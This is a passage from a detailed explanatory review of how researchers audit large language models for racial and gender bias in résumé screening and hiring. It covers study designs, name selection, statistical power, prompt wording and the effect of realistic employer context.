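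These leftover clues do not create a false gap, because all eight versions of an application contain the same ones. They could still make a real gap look smaller. If an interview sounds like it was given by a Black woman from Houston but carries a white man's name, the name may influence the model less than it would in a consistent application. The high scores on the perception check suggest that the name usually determined the model's answer when it had to state a race, but they do not measure how much the mixed signals affected its ratings.

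The leftover clues also matter to employers who hope to solve the problem by deleting names. When the researchers deleted the real applicants' names, GPT-3.5's selection rates for the groups changed relatively little compared with one another.

Real documents contain the clutter and the range of quality of a real applicant pool. That range helps address the unequal-spread objection, since the auditor doesn't have to guess how strong the typical applicant is. But the pool comes from one occupation and one district, and an auditor can't add stronger or weaker candidates than those who happened to apply.

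### Randomized attributes

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, wanted a wide range of applicants whose résumés had no leftover clues that systematically conflicted with their names. They downloaded 25,000 real résumés, 1,250 for each of 20 entry-level jobs. For each fictitious applicant, they drew work experience, education and skills at random from the distributions in these résumés, then added a random name. This produced about 361,000 résumés, split equally between Black women, Black men, white women and white men. GPT-3.5 scored each one from 0 to 100, using a short prompt that gave only the job title.

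In this design, each résumé gets only one name. The groups are therefore comparable on average, but their résumés are not identical, and some of the difference between two groups' scores comes from differences in the résumés they happened to receive. The researchers used a regression to reduce this noise. In slightly simplified notation, it is

score = α + γ + β × identity + θ × X + ε

where α is the usual score for the job, γ the usual score for the applicant's state, and X a list of résumé characteristics such as the number of skills, the length of education and the average time in each position. The researchers also adjusted for the applicant's last job title. The last term, ε, is whatever the other terms don't explain. The coefficient β is the gap of interest. It estimates how many points a group gains or loses compared with white men once the regression has accounted for everything else.

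| Compared with white men | Score (points) | Chance of scoring 80 or more (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.379 | +1.7 |
| White women | +0.223 | +1.4 |
| Black men | −0.303 | −1.4 |

Women scored 0.452 points higher than men. Black candidates overall scored 0.074 points lower than white candidates, which was not significant at the 0.05 level. An audit that compared candidates only by race would have missed two larger gaps that partly offset each other. Black women scored 0.156 points higher than white women, and Black men scored 0.303 points lower than white men.

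The pattern was similar in jobs with many or few women, and in jobs with many or few Black workers. It also held when the researchers put a real job posting in the prompt, with or without an equal-opportunity statement. They repeated the analysis on 500 random subsamples, each containing a fifth of the data, and the gaps stayed in the same direction. This rules out a handful of odd résumés as the cause, but it can't detect a flaw in the experiment's design, because all the subsamples come from the same experiment. The gains for women were larger, and the penalty for Black men smaller, for applicants from California or New York than for those from Florida, Georgia or Texas. The researchers treat this as only suggestive, since five states are too few to learn much about the role of politics.

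*Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, the published version of the study by An, Huang and colleagues, covers five models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3-70b. The differences in the chance of being hired were about 1 to 3 percentage points at a given cut-off. The researchers' own summary, VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five models scored women higher and that most scored Black men lower than white men, but a few lines later it describes both patterns as consistent across all five. The first description fits better with the published abstract, which attributes the bias against Black men to "many models."

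#### The price of one name per résumé

The summary also refers to "otherwise identical" résumés, which is not quite right, and the difference affects how many résumés an auditor needs. Suppose scores vary between résumés with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the model's randomness adds another 3. If every résumé appears under both names, the differences between résumés cancel out and only the randomness remains. If each résumé gets one name, both sources of variation stay in. With n résumés in each group, the variance of the gap is

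2 × 3² / n with both names on each résumé, and 2 × (10² + 3²) / n with one name on each.

The second is about 12 times the first. With 90,000 résumés per group, the one-name design can detect a gap of about 0.14 points, and the two-name design could detect the same gap with about 7,500. Controls such as those in the regression narrow the difference between the designs by explaining some of the variation between résumés. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a randomized design needs a large sample to detect a gap of a third of a point.

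In return, the results do not depend on a few particular documents. An odd phrase in one of ten templates could affect a tenth of the data, but no single phrase matters much across 361,000 random combinations. Clues to identity, such as the school attended, may still appear, but they are equally common under every kind of applicant name.

Drawing education, experience and skills separately makes the résumés less realistic. It can create a career that nobody has had, and a model might react to the odd combination. An and colleagues acknowledge that their résumés follow a standard format and are probably simpler and more alike than real ones. They also caution that results for entry-level jobs may not apply to skilled or managerial ones.

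### What half a point is worth

All three audits found gaps of about a point or less on a 100-point scale, or a small fraction of a point on a five-point one. Whether such a gap matters depends on how the employer uses the scores and how the model's scores are distributed.

Models tend to use only a few of the available scores. In the audit by An and colleagues, the most common scores were multiples of five. Gaebler and colleagues allowed only five possible scores, and GPT-3.5 never gave the lowest. They report that 23% of the real applicants got a 5, 57% a 4, 25% a 3 and 5% a 2. These shares add up to 110%, so at least one is wrong, but most candidates clearly got a 4 or a 5.

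Bunching near the top can hide a preference, because a candidate who gets a 5 under both names might have scored higher under one of them if the scale had gone higher. Coarse scores can also hide a small effect, because a name that makes a résumé slightly more attractive may not be enough to lift its score from 75 to 80. If the model's output is random enough that it sometimes returns 75 and sometimes 80, a favored name may make 80 a little more frequent, and the average over many repetitions will reflect this, whereas at a temperature of zero the model may return 75 every time.

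To see how a small gap in average score affects hiring, suppose a model scores 1,000 résumés under name A and again under name B, using only multiples of five. It gives 100 of them five points less under name B and the rest the same score, so the average is half a point lower.

| Score | Résumés under name A | Résumés under name B |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 150 | 150 |
| 75 | 250 | 310 |
| 80 | 350 | 310 |
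| 85 | 200 | 200 |
| 90 | 50 | 30 |
| Average score | 78.75 | 78.25 |

If the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 80, 60% pass under name A and 54% under name B. The gap is 6 percentage points, and the ratio of the two rates is 0.90, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. If the employer requires 90, the pass rates are 5% and 3%. The gap shrinks to 2 points, but the ratio falls to 0.60, well below the 0.80 the rule requires. With a cut-off of 70, everyone passes under both names.

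A résumé that drops by one five-point step fails exactly one cut-off that it would otherwise have passed. The average gap therefore equals five times the sum of the gaps in pass rates over all possible cut-offs. Here, the pass rates differ by 6 percentage points at 80, 2 at 85 and 2 at 90. These gaps total 10 percentage points, so the average gap is 5 × 0.10 = 0.5 points. An employer with a single cut-off sees only one of these gaps, and its size can't be calculated from the average alone.

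Roughly the same arithmetic applies to the penalty that An and colleagues found for Black men. If all scores were multiples of five, a gap of 0.303 points would mean that the differences in the share of candidates reaching each cut-off added up to about 6 percentage points. The difference at the cut-off of 80 was 1.4 percentage points. About 35% of all candidates reached that score, which works out at about 33% of Black men and 36% of Black women, the highest group. The ratio of these two rates is about 0.91, so the gap would easily pass the four-fifths rule at this cut-off, even though it is statistically very clear.

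VoxDev estimates that such effects could affect about 190,000 Black women, 820,000 white women and 150,000 Black men in the US labor force. Those totals assume the 80-point cut-off and would change if employers used a different one.

Among the real applicants in Texas, which groups passed more often depended on the cut-off. When Gaebler and colleagues counted only a rating of 5 as a pass, GPT-3.5 passed Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. When they also counted a 4, it passed white applicants more often, and when they counted a 3 as well, the groups were nearly equal. These comparisons are imprecise, and because they involve different people, they don't isolate the effect of a name. But an employer's published ratio could give opposite impressions depending on the cut-off.

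Some models also give the same applicants higher scores than others do, so a minimum rating of 4 may let most applicants through on one model and very few on another. Gaebler and colleagues found that almost all of their 11 models could raise concerns under the four-fifths rule for at least one cut-off. An auditor should therefore report the pass rates at every plausible cut-off along with the average gap. The auditor should also count the answers that contain no score, because an average can mislead if scores are missing more often for some groups than for others. Mixtral 8x7B gave unusable answers in nearly a quarter of cases.

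### Three audits of GPT-3.5

All three teams tested GPT-3.5, and they did not get the same answer.

| | Armstrong and colleagues | Gaebler and colleagues | An and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumés | 10 templates | 801 real applications | about 361,000 random combinations |
| Jobs | 10 occupations | school teaching | 20 entry-level jobs |
| Scale | 1 to 100 | 1 to 5 | 0 to 100 |
| Women compared with men | no significant gap | higher | 0.45 points higher |
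| Black compared with white candidates | 0.91 points lower on one question of three | higher | men 0.30 lower, women 0.16 higher |

The studies' treatment of résumé content might explain the disagreement, but so might their different jobs, names, questions and application materials. They may also have tested different models. Armstrong and colleagues used a snapshot (a dated, unchanging version of a model) called gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, while Gaebler and colleagues list gpt-3.5-turbo-0125. To find out which difference mattered, researchers would have to change one at a time.

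The results are more consistent on gender than on race. In two of the three audits, GPT-3.5 scored women higher, as did most or all of the other models each team tried. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, suspect that this difference comes from post-training, when developers adjust a model's behavior, partly to correct biases. VoxDev also lists overcorrection as a possible cause, alongside biased training data. Neither team tested the post-training explanation, which would require comparing the same model before and after that stage.

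These findings are about models from 2023 and 2024, most of which developers have since replaced. In 2026, Gao and colleagues used the yes/no format to measure gender gaps in callback rates. The gaps ranged from 5.8 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, to indistinguishable from zero for Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-3.5 had a gap of 1.9 points in the opposite direction from the gaps of ten newer models.

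## Choosing the names: how many and which, 2024

The three teams that tested GPT-3.5 on single résumés each chose their own names, which is another possible reason their results on race differed. A model might score Jamal lower than Greg but Darnell higher than Brad, so an auditor who used only one of those pairs would report a racial gap whose direction depended on the pair. The names in an audit are a sample of the names that could represent each group, and the result depends partly on which ones the auditor picks.

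### More prompts cannot replace more names

Suppose a model treats Black and white applicants alike on average, but its scores for individual names within each group vary with a standard deviation of s. An auditor picks k names at random for each group and sends m prompts with each name. If the answers for any one name vary with a standard deviation of σ, the variance of the measured gap is

2s² / k + 2σ² / (k × m)

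Sending more prompts per name shrinks only the second term. Ten thousand prompts about Jamal give a very precise score for Jamal but no information about Darnell. However many prompts the auditor sends, the standard error of the gap cannot fall below

√(2s² / k)

If s is 2 points on a 100-point scale, the limits are as follows.

| Names per group | Lowest possible standard error (points) | Smallest gap detectable 80% of the time (points) |
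|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 0.45 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.8 |

The last column is optimistic for small samples, because the auditor also has to estimate s from the same few names. Bloomberg used 100 names per group, while Armstrong and colleagues used four for each combination of race and gender. The limit applies to any claim about a group. It doesn't apply to the narrower claim that a model scores eight particular names differently, but few readers would be interested in that.

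An ordinary significance test on the individual answers does not account for variation between names. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 2 points between names and 5 points between answers for the same name, and the auditor sends 1,000 prompts for each of four names per group. The test gives a standard error of about 0.12 points, so any gap above roughly 0.24 points counts as significant. The true standard error is 1.42 points. Even if the model has no racial preference, the audit will report a significant gap about 87% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

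Psychologists have known about this problem since at least 1973, when Herbert Clark criticized language researchers for drawing conclusions about a whole language from the few words they had tested. Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny extended the criticism to social psychology in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012). Social psychologists might show participants photographs of particular Black and white people, but their analyses seldom accounted for the possibility that other photographs would give different results. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that, in extreme cases, standard tests could produce false positives at least ten times as often as intended.

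The remedy is to include a random effect for each name, a term that lets the name score somewhat above or below its group's average. In a simple version,

score = α + β × group + u + v + ε

where β is the gap between the groups, u the name's own deviation, v the base résumé's deviation, and ε the remaining randomness. The analysis estimates how much u varies and widens the margin of error on β accordingly. If every name appears on every résumé, the auditor can get nearly the same result by averaging the scores for each name and comparing those averages. Four names per group then count as four observations instead of 4,000.

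Auditors should also repeat the analysis with each name left out in turn, which requires no new prompts. Suppose four white names average 80, 80, 81 and 79 points, and four Black names average 80, 79, 81 and 72. The gap between the groups is 2 points, but it is zero without the name that averaged 72. The Denver audits of human employers had a similar weakness, since a single pair of testers produced most of the results that favored Black applicants.

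Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, point out that an auditor who uses only one name per group cannot distinguish a reaction to the name from a reaction to the group. They recommend using several names per group, though their own audit of medical advice used two. Two names are enough to reveal that responses differ between names, but they give a poor estimate of how much.

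### Official records and surveys

Auditors usually start with records that link names to race. Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024), in *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, took most of their first names from a database built on voter files in six Southern states, which estimates the racial makeup of the people with each name. They dropped names that appeared fewer than 200 times and used Social Security records to assign a gender to the rest. They then randomly picked 40 names for each combination of race and gender, 320 in all, from names with at least a 90% share in one racial group. The voter files had too few names for Hispanic men and for Asian men and women, so the researchers added some from mortgage records and lowered the threshold to 80% for the Asian names.

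A high threshold makes the racial signal clearer but the names less typical of the group. This audit could not include Kevin or Grace as Asian American names, because most people with those names are not Asian. Drawing at random from the eligible names meets the standard error formula's assumption of a random sample.

Records show which groups have a name, but readers may not associate the name with those groups. Some researchers therefore choose names using surveys of how people perceive them. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Wilson and Caliskan used Elizabeth Elder and Matthew Hayes's 2023 database, which rates names for each racial group on a scale from one to five, and calculated each name's distinctiveness as its highest rating minus its second highest. Every name they chose scored at least 0.66.

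Records and surveys sometimes give different results. Wilson and Caliskan list Jerome and Jackson as Black men's names and Elmer as a white woman's, although Bertrand and Mullainathan had dropped Jerome after their survey in Chicago. Neither records nor surveys measure what a language model associates with a name, so the auditor still has to ask the model, as Gaebler and colleagues did.

### How common a name is

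Some names appear far more often than others in a model's training data, and the model may respond to that difference in frequency instead of to race. Wilson and Caliskan tried to control for this by counting how often each first name appears in Dolma, a public collection of text with about three trillion tokens (words or parts of words). They used Dolma in place of the tested models' own training data, which is not public.

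The researchers began with the 20 most distinctive Black men's names, then chose 20 Black women's names that they described as about equally frequent. For the main comparison, they chose 20 white men's and 20 white women's names that were about 5.5 times as frequent, to match the ratio of white to Black people in the US population. They then added 40 white names about as frequent as the Black men's names, for a total of 120. The last name was always Williams, because it is common and roughly equal numbers of Black and white Americans have it.

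Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models derived from the language model Mistral 7B. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers instead of writing an answer, and texts with similar content get similar lists. A screening system can compare the list for each résumé with the list for a job description and keep the closest matches. Wilson and Caliskan did this with 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They first confirmed that résumés matched jobs in their own occupation more closely than jobs in other occupations.

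For each model and occupation, the researchers selected the 10% of résumés closest to each job description. They then used a chi-squared test to check whether the groups were equally represented. Each comparison had 27 tests, and the table gives the percentage in which each group had a significant advantage.

| Comparison (A against B) | A preferred | B preferred |
|---|---|---|
| White against Black | 85.1% | 8.6% |
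| Men against women | 51.9% | 11.1% |
| White men against white women | 18.5% | 25.9% |
| White women against Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% |
| Black women against Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% |
| White men against Black men | 100% | 0% |

The result for Black men is the most striking, but the 27 tests are not independent, since they all use the same 20 names for Black men and the three models all derive from Mistral 7B. If Mistral 7B happened to place several of those names far from the language of job descriptions, the same names could lower Black men's results in every test. The chi-squared test also doesn't account for variation between names. The percentages show how often a gap was significant but give little information about its size.

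Men's names had the advantage in 51.9% of tests overall, but within each race, women's names did better more often than men's. These results could both be true, because each comparison selects from a different pool of résumés, but the inconsistency makes the overall preference for men less convincing than the racial gap.

#### The reversal

When Wilson and Caliskan replaced the white names with the less frequent set, the racial result reversed, and the models preferred Black names in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The researchers interpret this as an effect of name frequency. They may be right, but almost every white name changed along with the frequency, so the reversal could also come from other differences between the old and new names.

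Half of the 20 less frequent white men's names are diminutives, including Timmy, Scotty, Donny and Bennie, while only two of the original 20, Danny and Stevie, clearly are. A résumé from Timmy Williams might look less professional than one from Nicholas Williams even to a model that had seen both names equally often. Testing the effect of frequency properly would require several sets of names at each frequency level, or an analysis that relates each name's results to its frequency within the same group.

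The frequency matching was also looser for women than for men. In the published lists, the median Black man's name appears about 1.8 million times in Dolma, and the median Black woman's name about 500,000 times. The less frequent white women's names have a median of about 1.8 million, nearly four times that of the Black women's names. In the main comparison, white women's names were about 20 times as common, rather than 5.5 times.

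Even an accurate match on these counts would be imperfect, because they include uses of a word that aren't names. May has the highest count, about 281 million, but most of those are presumably the month or the verb. Kenya is the most frequent Black woman's name, but the full name Kenya Williams appears only 588 times. An auditor could avoid some of these errors by excluding names that are also common words or places and by checking how often the full names appear.

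The better kind of frequency matching depends on what the audit is meant to find out. An employer wants to know how a system treats its actual applicants, and if the system favors familiar names, that is part of the harm to groups whose names are less common. A researcher who wants to know whether the model reacts to race itself should hold familiarity constant. The factor of 5.5 is only a rough guide to name frequencies in a real applicant pool, since a name's frequency also depends on how many people in a group share it.

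#### The length of the résumé

Wilson and Caliskan also reduced each résumé to a name and a job title. The share of gender tests with a significant gap rose from 63% to 85.2%, entirely because the models preferred women's names in 33.3% of tests instead of 11.1%. The share of significant race tests rose only from 93.7% to 96.2%, but the models became less consistent in which race's names they preferred, favoring white names in 62.9% of tests and Black names in 33.3%. The differences in selection rates grew for both race and gender.

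A name has more influence in a two-line document than in a full résumé, probably because it makes up a much larger share of the text. An audit with very short résumés may therefore overstate the gap that full résumés would produce, or even get its direction wrong.

### The same names in two tasks

Nghiem and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 3 two tasks with the same 320 names. In the hiring task, each prompt gave the model a list of names and an occupation, and the model had to choose one person. The prompt described the candidates as having similar education and experience but included no résumés. The researchers shuffled the names and repeated the task for 40 occupations. When the list had one name from each of the eight groups, they used 400 prompts per occupation.

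White women's names were the most frequent choice in 28 of the 40 occupations for GPT-3.5 and in 26 for Llama 3. Black women's names were the most frequent choice in no occupations for GPT-3.5 and in one for Llama 3. Black men's names were the most frequent choice in one occupation for GPT-3.5 and in two for Llama 3.

In the salary task, the researchers showed the model one candidate at a time and asked it to recommend an annual salary. The prompt in the main version included a short biography with no signs of gender. The researchers used 20 biographies for each of 28 occupations and paired every name with every biography, which produced 716,800 prompts across both models.

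| Compared with white men's names, number of occupations in which the model offered | GPT-3.5: less | GPT-3.5: more | Llama 3: less | Llama 3: more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 19 | 0 | 16 | 3 |
| Black men | 1 | 16 | 2 | 16 |
| Black women | 6 | 9 | 11 | 11 |

The models favored white women in the hiring task but usually offered them lower salaries than white men. They rarely chose Black men but often offered them higher salaries. Both tasks used the same names, so the names cannot explain the reversal. Nghiem and colleagues suspect that the training meant to align models with human preferences plays a part, but they did not test this. The model also had less information in the hiring task. It saw only names, so it had to choose by name or at random, whereas in the salary task it could also consider a biography.

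Several of the Asian women's names, including An, In, My and Loan, are also English words. A model choosing from a bare list might avoid some of them because they do not look like names, and this would appear in the results as a preference against Asian women. A biography with the sentence "The candidate's name is Loan" removes most of that ambiguity.

The salary gaps were small, mostly below 2%. The study's statistical model had a random effect for each biography but none for each name, so it probably understated the uncertainty. If offers for different names in the same group varied with a standard deviation of 1%, the standard error of a gap between two groups of 40 names would be at least 0.22 percentage points. A gap would then need to be about 0.44 points to be distinguishable from chance, but the study lists gaps as small as 0.2% as significant. Every occupation used the same names,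 so the consistent pattern across occupations is not independent confirmation.

### What 76 names showed about employers

Among human employers, names within a group apparently do not differ enough to matter, though the discussion above assumes that they do. Kline, Rose and Walters (2023), in *A Discrimination Report Card*, examined each of the 76 first names from their earlier experiment with large US companies. Each combination of race and gender had 19 names, nine from Bertrand and Mullainathan and ten from North Carolina speeding tickets.

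After correcting for sampling error, they estimated that contact rates varied with a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage point across all 76 names and 1.1 points between the four race and gender groups. Variation between groups cannot really exceed the total variation, so the estimates still contain some error, but they imply that race and gender explain nearly all of the variation. Differences between names within each group were not significant (the smallest p-value was 0.24).

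Kline and colleagues also ranked the names by contact rate, without using the race each name suggested. Only 8 of the top 38 names were distinctively Black. When the procedure sorted the names into two grades, 20 of the 23 names in the lower grade were distinctively Black.

The experiment could still have missed small differences between names within a group. With roughly 1,100 applications per name, each name's contact rate has a standard error of about 1.3 points. A test across all 76 names would detect a within-group standard deviation of half a point less than a quarter of the time, and one of a full point almost 90% of the time. A standard deviation of half a point would hardly affect the main result, a gap of 2.1 points, because with 38 names per race it adds only about 0.1 points of standard error.

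This finding does not justify using only a few names in an audit of a language model. One recruiter's dislike of the name Jermaine had little effect on the experiment's average, but a model's associations with Jermaine can affect every résumé with that name. Each audit has to measure whether the model's output varies among names within a group, which it can do by including a random effect for each name.

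Names also suggest class and birthplace, which limits what any of these audits can conclude. Kline and colleagues cite a survey by Charles Crabtree and others in which perceptions of social class varied about as much among names within a racial group as between groups. Wilson and Caliskan's Black men's names include Abdul, Ahmad and Mohammad, which may suggest a religion or a foreign birthplace, and many of the Asian names in Nghiem and colleagues' audit suggest an immigrant family. Using more names reduces the influence of associations specific to a few names, but not of those that most of the names share.

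### Other signals of race and gender

A name is only one way to signal a person's identity to a model. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four signals of a user's identity in 14.8 million prompts: a first name, an explicit label such as "Black male," earlier conversations, and a question written in African American English. The prompts were requests for medical, legal or salary advice rather than a hiring decision. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2.

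One 2024 audit used three separate lists, each with 50 names for every combination of race and gender. For each list, it measured how the Black names changed the model's answer to each prompt, compared with the same prompt without a name. These changes had a correlation of about 0.99 between lists, but the changes for Black and white names also had a correlation of about 0.99. Most of the agreement between lists may therefore come from adding any name at all, so it is weak evidence that the lists would produce the same racial gap.

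The effects of different kinds of signal were much less correlated. The effects of names had a correlation of about 0.84 with those of explicit labels, while the effects of dialect had an average correlation of only about 0.49 with those of the other signals. Changing the signal for a given group altered the answers more than changing the group with the same signal.

The choice of signal could also reverse the apparent bias. Tonneau and colleagues looked at nine combinations of task and model. In eight of them, at least one signal favored Black users while another favored white users, and their margins of error did not overlap. Gender signals conflicted in the same way in eight of the nine. A single signal pointed against the majority of signals 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. Names rarely did so, but the majority is not necessarily right. Dialect also changes the wording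 of the question, so some of its effect may have nothing to do with race.

One reason for the disagreement is that a first name can be a weak signal. When the researchers asked the models to identify the user's race and allowed "unknown" as an answer, GPT-5.2 identified users with Black names as Black in only 8.6% to 35.6% of cases, depending on the list. With explicit labels, it did so in 99.3% of cases. Gaebler and colleagues had found far higher recognition in job applications, where the models saw much more than a first name. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several realistic signals and reporting each result separately instead of pooling them.

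## Prompt wording and realistic context, 2024 to 2025

The wording of an audit prompt, like the set of names, is a sample, because an employer could ask the same question in thousands of ways. A gap that appears under one wording may shrink or reverse under another. A gap can also persist through every rewording of a short question and then change once the prompt includes the company details and hiring targets that a real employer would supply. Wording and context need separate tests because only added context changes the task.

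### What a second template adds

A prompt template is the fixed instruction text into which the auditor inserts the résumé and job description. Suppose a model gives white candidates an average of 70 and Black candidates 68 under one template, and 50 and 48 under a stricter one. The stricter wording costs both groups 20 points, so it cancels out of the gap. If a third template produces averages of 60 and 61, its general leniency cancels as well, but the gap has changed direction. What remains is the template's different effect on the two groups:

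gap under template t = β + d

where β is the average gap over all the templates the auditor might have written and d is this template's departure from it. The cancellation works only if both groups see every template.

If the gap has a standard deviation of 3 points across templates, an auditor who uses one template has 3 points of uncertainty about β, no matter how many résumés they test. With T templates, the uncertainty falls to 3 / √T.

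| Templates | Uncertainty from wording (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.9 |
| 42 | 0.5 |

The calculation is the same as for names and also assumes a random sample. Forty-two light edits of one sentence share that sentence's quirks, so they provide far less information than 42 independent templates would.

Each employer will use one template, so an employer also needs to know the spread across templates as well as the average. If β is 1 point and the standard deviation is 3, about 37% of templates will show a gap in the opposite direction.

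A template's leniency cancels out less completely in the yes/no format when groups are compared. If a template is so lenient that a model accepts nearly everyone, acceptance rates cannot differ much between groups, and a stricter template can reveal a preference that the lenient one hid.

### Gaps that moved or reversed

Gaebler and colleagues reworded their prompt four times for GPT-3.5 and saw little change. Results varied more in other audits from the same year, though most of those audits changed more than the wording.

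Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, asked GPT-4 for advice about named people and report that the answers consistently disadvantaged Black people and women across 42 templates. They used 40 names and repeated each prompt 100 times, for 168,000 responses. The templates cover 14 tasks, such as predicting a chess match and estimating an opening offer for a used car, each at three levels of detail. Each task has only one wording at each level, so the study provides a lot of evidence about the effect of context but little about the effect of rewording. Only nine templates concern hiring. They ask for an initial salary offer to a security guard, software developer or lawyer, first with no background, then with the candidate's age and experience, and then with a previous salary as well.

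Its results for purchases show how much context can matter. The table gives the average opening offer that GPT-4 recommended making to sellers with Black names and to sellers with white names.

| Item | No details (Black / white) | Description added (Black / white) | Estimated value also added (Black / white) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | $74 / $154 | $338 / $342 | $394 / $394 |
| Car | $16,410 / $18,718 | $8,175 / $8,199 | $12,315 / $12,461 |
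| House | $351,640 / $348,488 | $275,710 / $302,528 | $449,412 / $449,675 |

For the bicycle and the car, adding a description removed most of the gap. For the house, it created a gap of about $27,000 between Black and white sellers and reversed the gap between men and women. GPT-4 recommended offering men about $44,000 more than women without a description, and about $11,000 less than women with one. Some of the model's answers included the assumption that the white seller lived in a more expensive neighborhood.

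Salinas and colleagues conclude that including a relevant number in the prompt removes the disparity in most scenarios. The city council election was an exception. GPT-4 gave Black and white candidates the same 43% chance of winning when the prompt didn't mention fundraising, but when it said the candidate had raised $300,000, the averages were 45% for Black candidates and 52% for white candidates.

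An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, studied hiring decisions without using résumés. (This is a different team from the An and colleagues who scored 361,000 random résumés.) They asked five models to write an email telling a named applicant the outcome of an application, but didn't specify the outcome, so the model had to choose between acceptance and rejection. They combined five phrasings of the request, four of them paraphrases by ChatGPT, with 41 job settings and four levels of qualification to make 820 templates. With 300 names, the models wrote more than 2 million emails, which a classifier sorted into acceptances and rejections with the names hidden.

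Averaged over all the templates each model received, the highest and lowest group acceptance rates were only 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points apart. Individual templates had larger gaps, which partly offset each other in the average. When the prompt did not mention qualifications, Meta's Llama 2 13B accepted 34.8% of Black women and 30.6% of white men. Adding a sentence that described the applicant as somewhat qualified reversed the gap, a shift of about 8 points, with 33.1% of Black women and 37.1% of white men accepted. Mistral 7B accepted white women and white men at nearly the same rate when the prompt did not mention qualifications, but with "somewhat qualified" it accepted 42.9% of the women and 52.8% of the men.

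The sentence about qualifications adds information, so these reversals do not show the effect of rewording alone. An, Acquaye and colleagues could have measured that effect with their five phrasings, but they pooled them and did not report a gap for each. On the illustrative figures above, averaging over five phrasings would leave 1.3 points of uncertainty, which is large relative to gaps that are all below 4 points.

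The best evidence on prompt changes that preserve meaning comes from outside hiring. In *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2024) tested 12 open models on 2,016 multiple-choice questions about gender stereotypes. In one question, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, another sentence explains which of them takes the notes, and the model must identify the secretary. One of the study's bias scores is the model's accuracy when the facts fit the stereotype minus its accuracy when they contradict it, on a scale from −100 to 100.

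The researchers asked every question in nine formats that differed only in the task instruction and in whether the answer options had capital or lowercase letters. Each model's highest and lowest bias scores across the formats differed by 13 to 34 points. The range of nine random draws is about three standard deviations, so the standard deviation was roughly 4 to 11 points. Showing the models four worked examples first reduced the range for ten models and increased it for two. The models' ranking by bias also changed with the format, so which of two vendors' models appears more biased could depend on the template used.

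These were small models from 2022 and 2023, and the figures should not be applied to current models or to résumés. The sensitivity persists, however. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six locally run models fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names, and described the resulting bias as "highly sentence-dependent."

### Adding a real company

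Earlier audits had suggested that a simple instruction not to discriminate was enough to remove gaps by race and gender. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this held when the prompt was more like an employer's. They took real résumés from information technology workers, added names and pronouns that signaled a Black or white man or woman, and asked the model whether to interview the candidate. The main version asked for a yes or no answer.

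The bare prompt contained the résumé, a short instruction and a statement against bias. The realistic prompt also told the model that it was hiring for mid-level technology jobs at Meta, listed three locations, and included a long description of the company's culture from its careers page. The table shows each model's acceptance rate for Black candidates minus its rate for white candidates, in percentage points, and its overall acceptance rate. The figures are averages over four anti-bias statements, calculated from the published results.

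| Model | Gap, bare prompt | Gap with Meta details | Accepted, bare prompt | Accepted with Meta details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 84% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 80% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 75% | 59% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | 87% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 86% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 93% | 83% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 95% | 80% |

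Every model favored Black candidates more when the prompt included the company details. The gender gaps were mostly smaller and favored women, reaching 6.8 points for Mistral and 6.2 for GPT-4o. However, GPT-4o had already favored women by almost 4 points under the bare prompt.

#### Stricter hiring or a stronger preference?

The details also made the models much more selective, which could have widened the gaps without any change in how the models treated names. Neumark's bell-curve model can be used to estimate this effect roughly. In the bare prompt, Mistral's gap of 1.9 points at an acceptance rate of 87% corresponds to a shift in perceived merit of 0.09 standard deviations. The same shift at an acceptance rate of 40% would produce a gap of about 3.5 points. The actual gap was 11.6 points, so greater selectivity accounts for only a small part of the increase. Gemma 3 27B's results also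 suggest that selectivity was not the main cause, since its gap grew to 3.8 points while it still accepted 83% of candidates.

In another experiment, Karvonen and Marks recorded the open models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, for passages about Black and white people and about women and men. They used the difference between two groups' average activations as a direction representing race or gender. While the model read each résumé, they shifted its activations along those directions to the midpoint between the groups. Mistral still accepted about a third of candidates, but its racial gap under the Meta prompt fell to less than one percentage point. A low acceptance rate was therefore not enough to produce the gap without the racial signal.

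#### Reasoning and selectivity

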